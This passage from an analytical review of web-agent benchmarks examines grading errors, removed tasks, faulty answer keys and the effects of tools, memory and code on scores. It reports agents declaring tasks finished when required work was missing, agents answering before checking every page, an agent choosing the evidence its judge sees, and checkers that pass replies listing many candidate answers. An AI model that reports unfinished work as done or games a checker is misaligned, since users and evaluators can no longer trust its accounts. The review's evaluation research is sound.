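| Project Mariner | some "obsolete" tasks removed | three people per task | 83.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | LLM judge | 85.8% |
| Operator | 35 removed | LLM judge | 87.0% |
| Browser Use | 586 | LLM judge, with failures rechecked by people | 89.1% |

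Akkil and colleagues list Operator's grading method and the number of tasks removed as unknown. OpenAI reports both in *CUA eval extra information* (2025). It used a GPT-4o judge and a limit of 200 steps, compared with 15 in the original WebVoyager experiments. OpenAI also warns that results from different times, with different tasks removed, may not be directly comparable.

Later papers have compared such results anyway. *WebSight* (2025) reports 68% for its own agent on 50 tasks, with a standard error of nearly seven points, and lists it beside scores from the full benchmark. The same list gives Operator's score as 61.0%, which appears to be its Online-Mind2Web score, listed here by mistake. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports results on 590 tasks, scored by a majority vote of three GPT-4o judges, with all Google-dependent tasks moved to Bing.

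Location and bot protection also affect the scores. ESPN may hide ice hockey from its home page depending on where the visitor is, and Agent-E's developers ran their tests from India. They counted a run as a failure if a CAPTCHA (a test to keep bots out) stopped it. Most of the other developers did not report how they handled these cases.

Some tasks are worded in ways that leave graders to decide what counts as success. One task asks the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, although the intended goal was apparently only to find one. Another asks for the latest preprints about quantum computing, and a grader might accept a page of search results or insist on a named paper. The correct answer to a task about locksmiths that are "open now" depends on the time of day. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. Moving the dates changes the difficulty, because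 an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month.

Akkil and colleagues fixed these problems in a new version with 535 tasks. Each task names its website, and an agent fails if it finds the answer elsewhere. Dates are set relative to the day of the test. People may solve CAPTCHAs for the agent, but they may restart a run only after an outside problem such as a site outage. Two people graded each run against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time.

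Operator scored 68.6% on this version, 18 points below OpenAI's figure. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. Akkil and colleagues made the test harder by replacing easy tasks with more demanding ones, though they present the lower score as a sign of more rigorous evaluation. If they replaced the whole 15%, and Operator would have passed all the old tasks but failed all the new ones, the replacements alone would lower its score from 87% to 72%. The real effect was probably smaller, but it can't be separated from the effects of stricter grading and the rule about websites.

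The team also has a commercial interest in the result, since its members work at Emergence AI, whose Agent-E competes with Operator. The size of the drop still seems plausible, because Xue and colleagues found a larger one with different tasks and graders.

### What Browser Use removed and changed

Of the navigation scores, Browser Use's 89.1% has the largest gap to WebDS, so its details matter most. Zunic reports removing 55 tasks as impossible, which would leave 588, but gives the total as 586. Examples of the removed tasks include a recipe for chocolate chip cookies and products for which Apple no longer shows a price. Browser Use also added a year to dates that had passed, changed the judge's instructions slightly and let the judge answer "unknown".

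Akkil and colleagues say that many of the 55 tasks were difficult but not impossible. Skyvern (2025) removed only eight tasks, such as one asking when Apple's Vision Pro headset would be released, which made no sense after the release. According to Akkil and colleagues, Skyvern kept a task about a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe but lowered the required rating to 4.5 stars. If Zunic had this task in mind, it may be an example of a difficult task that one company called impossible and another made easier.

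The removals can't account for much of the score. Browser Use's success rate of 89.1% on 586 tasks is about 522 successes. Even if it had failed every removed task, it would have scored about 81% on the full 643.

Browser Use disclosed most of this by publishing its code and its list of removed tasks. In the notes to that code, the company calls WebVoyager "a terrible dataset" because many tasks are impossible or very ambiguous. It still used the score to announce a state-of-the-art agent.

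### Wrong answer keys in WebArena

WebArena's sites don't change, so it avoids outdated dates and missing products. Its main weakness is its reference answers and the programs that check agents' answers. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same scaffold on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out those on the map site. They then reviewed by hand the 229 tasks that all three agents failed.

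Of those 229 tasks, 75 had wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions, and 59 had faulty scoring. These 134 tasks are about 20% of the 684, so even a perfect agent would score only about 80%. That is close to the 78% graduate students scored in the original study, and some of their apparent failures may be due to the same faults.

In one faulty task, the agent must buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that this can't be done, because the shop has no way to sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed. In other tasks, the checker requires an exact match although the instructions don't require a bare answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence fails.

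The true number of faulty tasks may be higher, because the team did not review tasks that at least one agent passed. The map site's search accepts "cafe near NYU" but not "Starbucks near NYU", and location searches stopped returning results in April 2025. For some questions, such as which airports are within 30 km of a museum, agents gave correct answers from memory instead of using the map.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also found that WebArena rejects good work. Of 23 WebArena runs scored as failures, 5 were successes (22%, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%). In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. The same audit traced 21.7% of the failures it examined on AssistantBench to broken tasks, caused by problems such as defunct search engines and CAPTCHAs. AssistantBench is the research benchmark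 that Kapoor and colleagues ran alongside Online-Mind2Web. Its scores may therefore understate what agents can do, and part of the drop from navigation to research on their leaderboard may not be real.

These audits looked only at failures, so they could raise a score but not lower it. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), which covers a smaller version of the benchmark, also rechecked only failed runs, but it changed a verdict only when the evidence showed that the agent had met every requirement. It also published the scores from before and after the changes, whereas Browser Use published only its corrected WebVoyager score.

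### Errors that inflate WebArena scores

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for undeserved passes. Some WebArena checkers only test whether the reference answer appears in the agent's reply, so an agent can pass by listing many possible answers. When a task can't be done and the agent should say so, the LLM judge accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

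To find the net effect, graders need to review both passes and failures. *AgentRewardBench* has such data, which Xue and colleagues reprint:

| Model | WebArena score from people | WebArena score from the official rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The rules scored every model too low, by 12 points on average. Of the runs that the rules passed, 79% were real successes. If that rate was similar for all four models, the rules wrongly passed about 5 of every 100 runs and wrongly failed about 18. The rate of wrong passes is close to Zhu and colleagues' upper estimate, and the rate of wrong failures is close to the 20% of tasks that Miyai and colleagues found faulty, although the three teams used different methods.

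Benchmark-specific instructions can also inflate scores, and correcting the answer keys would not fix this. OpenAI reports that the model behind Operator scored 58.1% on WebArena with instructions written for each site. In one example prompt, OpenAI asks the agent for the best-selling product of 2022 and explains that the store's back office has a tab for generating reports, which is most of what the agent needs to know. OpenAI also told the agent what format the checker expected, which prevents many unfair failures. Neither kind of instruction would help on an unfamiliar website.

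OpenAI modelled these instructions on an earlier agent called STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 with a score of 35.8%. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) calls that score misleading for developers choosing an agent for real use. WebArena has no held-out tasks, so developers can tune an agent to its sites without showing that the agent works anywhere else.

### WebArena-Verified

The most thorough repair is ServiceNow's WebArena-Verified. The team kept the original websites and reviewed every task, its reference answer and its checker. ServiceNow reports that the new version reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one agent it tested, but doesn't specify whether this means 11 percentage points or 11% of the earlier number.

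ServiceNow removed the LLM judge and the search for matching text within a longer reply. The agent must now return its answer in a fixed format that separates the type of task, the outcome and the data. A program converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" both count. If a task is impossible, the agent must give a reason, such as missing permission, instead of a general "N/A".

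The new checker also reads a record of the traffic between the browser and the website, which shows what the agent did. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of an agent that had to retrieve some data but only opened the page containing it. The original checker passed the agent because it had reached the right address, but the new one fails it. The original benchmark sometimes gave full credit for navigation when the task also required extracting information, an error that is particularly relevant to data analysis.

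*Web$hell* leaves 23 of the 812 tasks out of its evaluation because the Wikipedia files they need would not download. The hard subset has 137 tasks in ServiceNow's paper but 258 on its release page, so a score on it means little unless the developer says which version they used.

### How much of the gap these errors explain

Browser Use's scores on WebVoyager and WebDS are 76 points apart. Nobody has independently regraded its WebVoyager runs, but the audits can be used to estimate how much the errors could have inflated the score.

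The effect of lenient grading depends on how often the judge passes failed runs. On Online-Mind2Web, people failed 70.0% of Browser Use's runs, and the WebVoyager judge disagreed with people on 28.7% of all runs. If every disagreement was a false pass, the judge passed a share f = 28.7/70.0 = 0.41 of the failures. Suppose that the same share applied on WebVoyager, and that the company's manual review caught every success the judge had missed. The reported score r and the true score p are then related by

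r = p + f(1 − p), so p = (r − f)/(1 − f) = (0.891 − 0.41)/0.59 ≈ 0.82.

Lenient grading would then have added about eight points, roughly the same as the largest possible effect of removing tasks. Together, the two corrections lower the score to 74%.

Shortcuts have a larger effect. If Browser Use solved all of the 51% of tasks that the simple search agent could solve, its success rate on the other 49% would be (0.743 − 0.51)/0.49, or about 48%.

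| Correction to the WebVoyager score | Browser Use on WebVoyager | Gap to WebDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 76 points |
| Count removed tasks as failures | 81% | 68 points |
| Allow for lenient grading | 82% | 69 points |
| Both of these | 74% | 61 points |
| Both, and leave out tasks that one search can solve | 48% | 35 points |

The last row is a rough estimate. The search agent attempted only 100 tasks, so the 48% could be anywhere from about 34% to 56%. The assumptions also bias the score downward, because some of the removed tasks really were impossible. Even so, the corrections remove only a little over half of the gap.

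The Online-Mind2Web result is a more serious problem for the comparison with WebDS. Human graders gave Browser Use 30.0% on that benchmark, just 17 points above its WebDS score. Most of the 76-point gap between WebVoyager and WebDS therefore also appears between WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, which both test navigation rather than data analysis. The remaining 17 points are too large a difference to be chance, given a standard error of about three points, but the software versions and tools also differed. The drop from WebVoyager to WebDS is good evidence that WebVoyager is easy, but much weaker evidence that data analysis is harder for agents than other demanding work on the web.

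WebDS also relies on an LLM judge, so it has grading errors too. Its judge compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, so it is less likely to accept a confident false claim than the WebVoyager judge, which usually has no reference. Wrong reference answers could still lower the scores, but people completed about 90% of the WebDS tasks they tried, so these errors probably affect at most a tenth of those tasks. Even if Browser Use's true WebDS score is 20%, the upper limit estimated earlier, it is still about 28 points below the lowest WebVoyager estimate in the table.

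Correcting the errors widens the gap between AgentOccam's scores on WebArena and WebDS. It scored 45.7% on WebArena, which unfairly fails agents on about a fifth of its tasks, and 4.8% on WebDS. If AgentOccam would have done as well on those WebArena tasks as on the rest, its true score there was about 57%, and the gap grows from 41 points to 52. However, this correction doesn't account for tuning. AgentOccam's developers designed and tested it on WebArena's public tasks, and none of these audits measured how much of its score would carry over to tasks the developers had never seen.

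## Experiments that change only the task or only the tools

Browser Use scored 17 points lower on WebDS than on a demanding navigation benchmark, but the two tests differed in websites, tools and software version as well as tasks. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of the drop. Some researchers have written harder tasks for the same websites and agents. Others have kept the tasks the same and changed what the agent remembers, which tools it has, or whether it can write code.

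### Harder tasks on the same websites

WebChoreArena, the benchmark for which Miyai and colleagues audited WebArena, has 532 tasks on four of WebArena's sites: the shop, the store's back office, the forum and GitLab. The tasks are chores, meaning long routine jobs with a clear goal, and 65 of them span several sites. Each task has one or two of four labels:

- **Massive memory:** the agent must collect many items, such as the review scores on a category page.
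- **Calculation:** the agent must do arithmetic on what it has collected.
- **Long-term memory:** the agent must carry information between pages, for instance by reading pricing rules on one page and applying them to an order on another.
- **Others:** the agent must use an unusual function of the site, such as assigning labels in GitLab.

One calculation task is to add up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. Suppose the forum lists 25 posts per page. The agent reads the 25 comment counts on the first page and adds them to get 612. When it clicks "More", the first page drops out of the model's input, so the model must already have written down the total and the number of posts covered. On the second page it needs only the first 15 posts, which have 288 comments, so the answer is 900. If it also counts the 16th post, which has 21 comments, it answers 921 and fails. The navigation takes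 a few clicks, and nearly all the difficulty is in reading, counting and keeping track.

The team also tried to avoid WebArena's annotation errors. Three people checked the tasks for each site, and the instructions specify the answer format. A language model grades only 24 of the tasks, and people agreed with 70 of the 72 verdicts they reviewed, so faulty grading is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

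GPT-4o scored 42.8% on WebArena in the team's own test. On WebChoreArena it scored 6.8% with AgentOccam and 3.4% with BrowserGym, another widely used scaffold. GPT-5 did far better:

| Site | People | GPT-5, BrowserGym | GPT-5, AgentOccam | GPT-4o, AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 64.0% | 43.6% | 56.4% | 10.3% |
| Store's back office | 46.7% | 61.4% | 43.9% | 4.5% |
| Forum | 45.0% | 44.0% | 53.8% | 9.9% |
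| GitLab | 41.4% | 48.8% | 41.7% | 7.1% |
| Several sites | 57.1% | 35.4% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| All tasks | 50.2% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 6.8% |

To find out whether navigation caused the failures, Miyai and colleagues recorded whether each agent, running in BrowserGym, reached a page that the task required. Of the 132 tasks in the store's back office, GPT-4o reached the page in 86 (65.2%) but solved only 3 (2.3%). GPT-5 reached it in 97 and solved 81, so it improved much more at doing the work than at finding the page. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page at least as often as GPT-5 on all four sites, yet solved fewer tasks on each.

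This is some of the best evidence that navigation and data work are separate abilities, but it is limited because the test covers only one page per task. An agent that reached the first page of a product list may still have missed other pages it needed, and GPT-5 sometimes answered before looking at them all.

The results also roughly carry over to live websites. On 70 chores that the team wrote for real sites, GPT-4o scored 5.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3% and GPT-5 31.4%. The models ranked in the same order as on WebChoreArena, but the two stronger ones scored 12 to 17 points lower on the live sites. The team reports that many live sites blocked the agents and that changing content made results hard to verify.

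### What people scored

Eight students attempted one task from each of WebChoreArena's 117 templates and completed 50.2% of them. They scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5 in BrowserGym, but the standard error of the human score is about 4.6 points, so this lead is weak support for Miyai and colleagues' statement that people outperformed the agents. GPT-5 scored higher than the students on the back-office and GitLab tasks.

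GPT-4o scored more than 40 points below people, which is a large gap. GPT-5 scored below 50%, but that is not evidence of a similar gap, because people did not clearly do better. The team attributes the students' mistakes to missed instructions and miscounting rather than to flawed tasks.

People's scores also fell between the two benchmarks. Graduate students completed 78% of the WebArena tasks they tried, 28 points more than different students did on WebChoreArena. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) reports that an agent of that name, running on GPT-5, completed 72.6% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. The same agent scored 47.9% on WebChoreArena, a drop of 25 points. The comparison is approximate because the students and the versions of WebArena differed, but the similar drops suggest that for a strong agent, most of the decline comes from the tasks being harder for anyone.

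An agent can score as well as a student and still not be useful. Someone who needs the number of comments on 40 posts needs the right number, and an analyst would probably export the data to a spreadsheet instead of reading it off the screen. The students' 50.2% is a low bar for software because it measures how well people sustain attention on tedious work.

People may still outperform agents on tasks that span several sites. They completed 57.1% of these tasks, compared with 35.4% for the best GPT-5 agent and 38.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserGym. But the human score is based on about 15 tasks, so its standard error is about 13 points. The 22-point lead over GPT-5 is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

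### Selecting tasks that agents fail

The way Miyai and colleagues developed the tasks makes the scores harder to interpret. They tried early ideas on an agent that ran on Claude, looked for its limitations and refined the tasks accordingly. This is a sensible way to build a test that separates strong models from weak ones, but it favours tasks that agents fail. A low score therefore doesn't show that agents would do as badly on a random sample of chores.

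Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) filtered tasks more strictly for *WebArena-Pro*, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, including a team chat, a music service and a dashboard tool. They ran an agent on each candidate task and discarded the task if the agent solved it on the first attempt.

A filter like this can lower scores considerably even if nobody rewrites a single task. Suppose that an agent solves half of the candidate tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. The first attempt removes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, leaving 5% and 35% of the original pool. If the same agent then attempts the remaining tasks again, its expected score is

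(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3) / 0.40 = 37.5%.

The selection alone lowers the score by more than 22 points. The effect should be smaller for agents that fail on different tasks from the agent used as a filter. Neither team reports how many ideas it dropped or changed, so readers can't correct the published scores for this effect.

### Chaining one task to the next

*MMInA* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested how agents handle consecutive subtasks, using 1,050 tasks on 14 websites. It calls each subtask on one website a hop. A hop may be an action, such as booking a hotel, and need not supply information for an answer. Tasks average 2.85 hops, the longest has ten, and the agent must complete the hops in order.

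GPT-4V, the best model tested, completed 42.9% of tasks with one hop, 3.0% of those with two to four hops and none of the longer ones. People completed 99%, 95% and 88%. These are old models, and the low scores say little about current agents, but the results for the first hop are still interesting:

| Hops in the task | GPT-4V, first hop | Gemini Pro Vision, first hop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.5% | 69.3% |
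| 3 | 22.7% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 41.7% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 31.0% |

Both models did much worse on the first hop when more hops followed, even though the team had matched the first hops for meaning. Long tasks therefore can't be harder only because each hop adds another chance to fail, since the first hop would then be equally hard in all of them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the agents searched. The instructions for a single-hop task named one website, so an agent that got stuck kept trying there and often succeeded. Instructions for longer tasks named every website involved, so an agent stuck on the flight site might try the travel guide, find that it could not book a flight there, and return having lost track of what it had already tried. Some agents also completed a hop without noticing and never moved on to the next.

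The team says that agents generally did well when given each hop as a separate task. It reports no scores for that test, and 42.9% on single-hop tasks is a modest starting point. The comparison would be more convincing with results for the same hops alone and in sequence.

Moving between sites still causes trouble for the newest agents, though far less. Kerboua and colleagues tested 13 agents on 204 tasks within one application and 96 across two or more. Every agent did worse on the second group. Claude Opus 5.5, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, scored 65.7% within one application and 55.2% across several. GPT-6.1 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex, scored 67.2% and 52.1%. Gemma 4 31B, in a scaffold that mostly clicks and types, scored 38.2% and 13.5%. Tasks across several applications may also be harder for other reasons, since they probably take more steps, and there is no human score for comparison.

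### The same tasks on altered websites

Agents can also fail when the data work gets no harder. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, kept the instructions and the definition of success the same and changed only the website. They built 519 pairs of tasks on seven self-hosted sites. In each pair, the agent attempted the task once on the normal site and once with an obstacle that a competent user could overcome, such as a slow response, a decoy record or a "Saved" message when the server had saved nothing.

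Six agents, all using the Browser Use software with recent models, had an average task completion rate 22.9 percentage points lower when there was an obstacle. This drop is larger than the 17-point gap between the older Browser Use agent's scores on Online-Mind2Web and WebDS, so a gap of that size can occur without any added data analysis. People attempted 140 of the tasks, and their completion rate fell by 10.0 points on the first try and 5.7 when they repeated the task.

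Yin and colleagues also report that the agents failed, on average, about half of the tasks they had solved on the normal site. This figure overstates the effect, because an agent that repeats a task on an unchanged site will sometimes fail too. The 22.9-point difference doesn't have this problem, since chance affects both results in each pair.

In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. An agent that doesn't check whether its work was saved may also fail to check whether a table has finished loading or a filter has taken effect, and either mistake would make a calculation wrong. The study didn't test this.

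### What the agent remembers

BrowserGym lets the model write a memory entry at every step, alongside its reasoning and action, and includes all these entries in later inputs. AgentOccam instead has the model list the most relevant elements of each page, and includes those elements in later inputs, or a summary if they are too long. To keep anything else, the model must use a separate "note" action. In the forum example, a BrowserGym agent could record the running total as it clicked "More", while an AgentOccam agent would have to use a step for the note or rely on its summary.

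Miyai and colleagues found that BrowserGym did better than AgentOccam on massive-memory tasks, and they attribute this to a difference between the two agents. The gaps were largest on tasks that span several sites. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 38.5% of these tasks with BrowserGym and 3.1% with AgentOccam, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 35.4% and 12.3%.

The scaffolds differ in more than memory, and those other differences could also be causes. Both had a limit of 50 steps, but BrowserGym has browser tabs and can take several actions per step, while AgentOccam has no tabs and takes only one. With GPT-5, AgentOccam did better on the shop and the forum, so its memory design is not a handicap everywhere.

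Removing one component from an agent is a fairer test. According to *ColorBrowserAgent*, success on WebArena-Lite fell from 72.6% to 68.8% without the component that summarises progress, and to 65.4% without stored knowledge about each website. The first drop is about six of the 165 tasks and could easily be chance. The second is about twelve tasks, which suggests that knowing the site may matter at least as much as keeping track of progress.

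When Zhang and colleagues added records of an agent's previous tasks to its instructions, Gemini Pro Vision's success rate rose from 1.5% to 10.6% on tasks of two to four hops and from 28.9% to 39.2% on single-hop tasks. Including two past tasks usually worked best, and including more sometimes confused the model. The records probably helped by showing the model how to operate similar sites, since they came from other tasks and could not contain the facts needed for the current one.

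Giving agents a place to take notes made little difference. Miyai and colleagues told agents about WebArena's scratchpad page and ran them on 169 massive-memory tasks. GPT-5 used the page in 12 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 29. GPT-5's score fell from 50.3% to 47.9% and Gemini's rose from 35.5% to 38.5%, but neither change is clear. Some agents visited the scratchpad for no reason and then went on to unrelated pages.

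The same team tested whether WebArena's calculator page helped agents on 215 calculation tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 used it relatively often, mostly for sums it didn't need help with, and scored 33.0% with and without it. GPT-5 used it in only two tasks and seems to have had little need for it. In one task, GPT-5 averaged prices across more than 100 categories and was wrong only in the second decimal place. Its common mistakes were miscounting items, stopping before it had seen every page and forgetting to sort or filter, none of which a calculator can fix.

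### Ready-made tools

A tool can also replace a series of clicks and keystrokes. A search tool takes a product name and returns the results, so the agent doesn't have to find the search box, type and press Enter. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing collections of tools with five models on single-site WebArena tasks.

People wrote the tools in Hybrid-Agent, which connect directly to each website's programming interface (API), a channel through which software can request data without opening a page. GPT-5-mini wrote the tools in WALT, and GPT-4o wrote those in SkillWeaver. Each cell gives the success rate without and with tools:

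| Model | Hybrid-Agent (tools by people) | WALT (tools by GPT-5-mini) | SkillWeaver (tools by GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% → 42.7% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% |

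Tools written by people raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points. Tools written by a model helped mainly when the agent ran on a weaker model, which Lou and colleagues describe as passing ability from a strong model to a weak one. To test this further, they had different models write the tools. GPT-5-nano gained each time, while GPT-5 gained only from its own tools, by about one point.

They also conclude that model-written tools often make strong models worse, but the evidence for that is weaker. GPT-5 lost two points on WebArena in both collections. With about 760 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is around 2.5 points, so it is safer to say that the tools didn't help.

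GPT-5 completed 52.9% of the tasks in WALT's scaffold without tools, more than the 49.9% it completed in Hybrid-Agent with hundreds of tools per site. The human-written tools may have helped partly by making up for Hybrid-Agent's weak way of browsing. For example, Hybrid-Agent normally gives the model no screenshots, and adding them raised GPT-5's score without tools from 39.6% to 46.7% on the store's back office.

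A larger or more elaborate collection of tools wasn't necessarily better. SkillWeaver averages 88 tools per site, compared with eight in WALT, but agents never used many of SkillWeaver's tools. Some, such as one that searches for products and marks them as on sale, were so specific that they applied to almost no other task. The team recommends simple tools that can be combined and that cover most of a site's functions, leaving the planning to the agent.

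Tools also generally increased the amount of text the model had to process, and only WALT reduced the number of steps. When the team rewrote SkillWeaver's tools as plain-language advice, GPT-5 did better with the advice than with the tools or with neither. GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way, possibly because it was too weak to select the right advice to follow.

### Letting the agent write code

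The first attempts to use code on WebChoreArena went badly. OpenHands, a software development agent with a terminal, a file editor and a browser, scored 33.1%, compared with 48.3% for BrowserGym. It matched BrowserGym on GitLab and scored lower on the other sites. This is surprising because code should suit data analysis better than clicking does, since a program can collect 40 comment counts in a loop and add them up without a mistake.

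Miyai and colleagues also tried a version of BrowserGym in which the model writes its actions as Python code. With GPT-5, this version completed 19.6% of a 102-task sample, compared with 50.0% for the standard version. They don't explain the drop. Being able to run code may help little on this benchmark because agents have to read the data off the page first. The tasks assume no access to the sites' APIs, and the instructions for the back office tell agents not to export or download files.

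A later system from Microsoft Research did much better with code. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues give the model a terminal and let it write programs that control the browser. A program might open a page, fill in a whole form, save a screenshot and print the result. The model reads the output, corrects the program and runs it again. Files and logs persist between steps, but the browser can start afresh each time.

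With GPT-5.4, Webwright scored 86.7% on Online-Mind2Web. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks that span several websites, it scored 60.1%, compared with 33.5% for the same model on its own. The previous best was 44.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

Writing code was not the only change that could explain the 27-point gain. Webwright also condenses its history into a summary every 20 steps. To keep the agent from stopping too early, it requires the agent to run its final program from scratch and pass its own review of the logs and screenshots before finishing. This check could account for a good part of the improvement, since Yin and colleagues' agents often finished with work undone. A step in Webwright can also include more work than a step elsewhere, because one program can perform dozens of actions.

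The Online-Mind2Web score also needs some caution. An LLM judge graded the runs using screenshots that the agent itself had chosen to save, so the agent could have unintentionally left out evidence of a mistake. No human checked the judge's verdicts.

Zhou, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) separated more of these effects in *OpenGCUA*. They used 82 tasks from OSWorld-v2, a benchmark of work on a desktop computer, and scored partial completion from 0 to 100. With each of four models, they compared an agent that could only click and type, one that could also run terminal commands, and their full design. In that design, the model writes programs with loops and conditions that mix clicks and commands, and it decides when to take a new screenshot.

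| Model | Clicks and typing | Plus terminal commands | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| Average | 41.3 | 57.4 | 64.2 |

Terminal access accounts for about 16 points of the average 23-point gain, and the rest of the design for about seven. The weaker models gained most. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model when limited to clicks, rose from 67.1 to 75.7 with the full design, and the share of tasks it fully completed rose from 36.6% to 46.3%. It also needed a third as many steps.

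These results support letting agents run code, but they may not apply to the web. The Alibaba team left out every task that needed internet access. On a desktop, the agent can open its files from the terminal, whereas a website may show its data only on the page.

In a rough comparison by Kerboua and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of web tasks in a click-and-type scaffold and 48.0% in OpenCode, a coding agent with browser controls. The two scaffolds also handled audio and video differently, but the gap was slightly larger on tasks with neither (26.2% and 47.5%). The team warns that such differences can't generally be attributed to the model or the scaffold alone.

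### Whether the interface or the reasoning is to blame

If clicking and reading pages were the main obstacle, agents should do much better when they can bypass the browser. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues tested this at ServiceNow in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), using 729 tasks on three business platforms. They ran the same models with a browser, with a set of ready-made tools, and with a terminal from which the models could write their own requests to the platform's API.

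| Model | Browser | Ready-made tools | Terminal | Cost per task, browser | Cost per task, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 32.9% | 72.7% | $3.29 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.2% | 78.7% | $3.97 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 38.8% | 73.5% | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 37.1% | 77.5% | $0.69 | $0.09 |

Three of the four models had almost the same success rate with the browser as with the terminal. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better with the terminal. On GitLab, where the team adapted its tasks from WebArena, all four models did better with the browser. The terminal's clear advantage was its cost, which was two to eight times lower.

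The ready-made tools did worst because they lacked necessary functions. On the ServiceNow platform, agents had 83 tools and completed less than 19% of the tasks. On ERPNext, a business management system, the three models other than Claude Opus 4.6 completed 56% to 63% with only seven general tools for reading and changing records. This fits Lou and colleagues' advice to cover a site's functions with simple tools.

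So on office tasks, the browser seems to make recent models slower and more expensive without preventing them from succeeding. This conclusion is limited because the browser agents could run JavaScript inside the page as well as click, and because most of the tasks involve finding or changing records, which takes much less computation than the tourism forecast in WebDS.

Evidence for the role of reasoning comes from keeping the interface and changing how much the model thinks before it acts. Miyai and colleagues ran GPT-5 in BrowserGym at a low reasoning setting and at the default, on 102 tasks:

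| Task type | Low reasoning | Default reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Massive memory | 5.6% | 44.4% |
| Calculation | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Long-term memory | 22.5% | 38.8% |
| Others | 27.2% | 81.8% |

The groups are small, but the gains on memory and calculation are larger than nearly any gain from tools or code. The pages, available actions and underlying model were the same. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved by 6 to 18 points on every task type with reasoning turned on. At its low setting, GPT-5 performed more like GPT-4o on massive-memory tasks, even though it had the knowledge and training of a much newer model.

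Reasoning therefore seems to limit the older agents in the WebDS and GTA comparisons more than the interface does. The interface matters more on long tasks, where the agent must repeat an operation many times or keep track of several sites, and code makes that work shorter and cheaper. The two also interact, because a model has to plan well to write a useful program, and the program reduces how much the model must hold in memory.

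None of these experiments adds code execution to a browsing agent on a web data analysis benchmark while keeping everything else the same. WebDS comes closest, but Hsu and colleagues didn't report how Browser Use did without the data tools they added. The nearest recent evidence comes from the benchmark by Kerboua and colleagues, where 16 analytics tasks use a dashboard tool and a sales database. Codex and Claude Code each completed 62.5% of these tasks, close to their 62.3% on the whole benchmark. With so few tasks, the true rates could be more than 20 points higher or lower, but there is no sign that current coding agents do worse on this kind of data work than on other web tasks.

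## What task mix and compounding errors can explain

Two simple explanations could account for much of the drop in scores from WebVoyager to WebDS, even if agents are not especially bad at working with data. WebDS may contain more tasks of difficult types, or its tasks may be longer, so that small error rates compound over more steps. Each explanation can be written as a formula and tested against the published scores.

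### Task mix

A benchmark score is an average of the success rates on each type of task, weighted by how common the type is. If type k makes up a share wₖ of the tasks and the agent completes a fraction rₖ of them, the score is

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ.

For Browser Use with GPT-4o on the three difficulty tiers of WebDS, this gives

(247 × 21.9% + 275 × 7.0% + 348 × 11.2%) / 870 = 12.9%,

which is the overall score that Hsu and colleagues report. If every WebDS task were easy, the score would be 21.9%, or 9 points higher. The paper's introduction puts the agent's WebVoyager score at 81.1%, a gap of 68 points, so the mix of tiers explains at most 9 of the 68. No other mix of the same tiers could explain more, because an average can't exceed its highest component.

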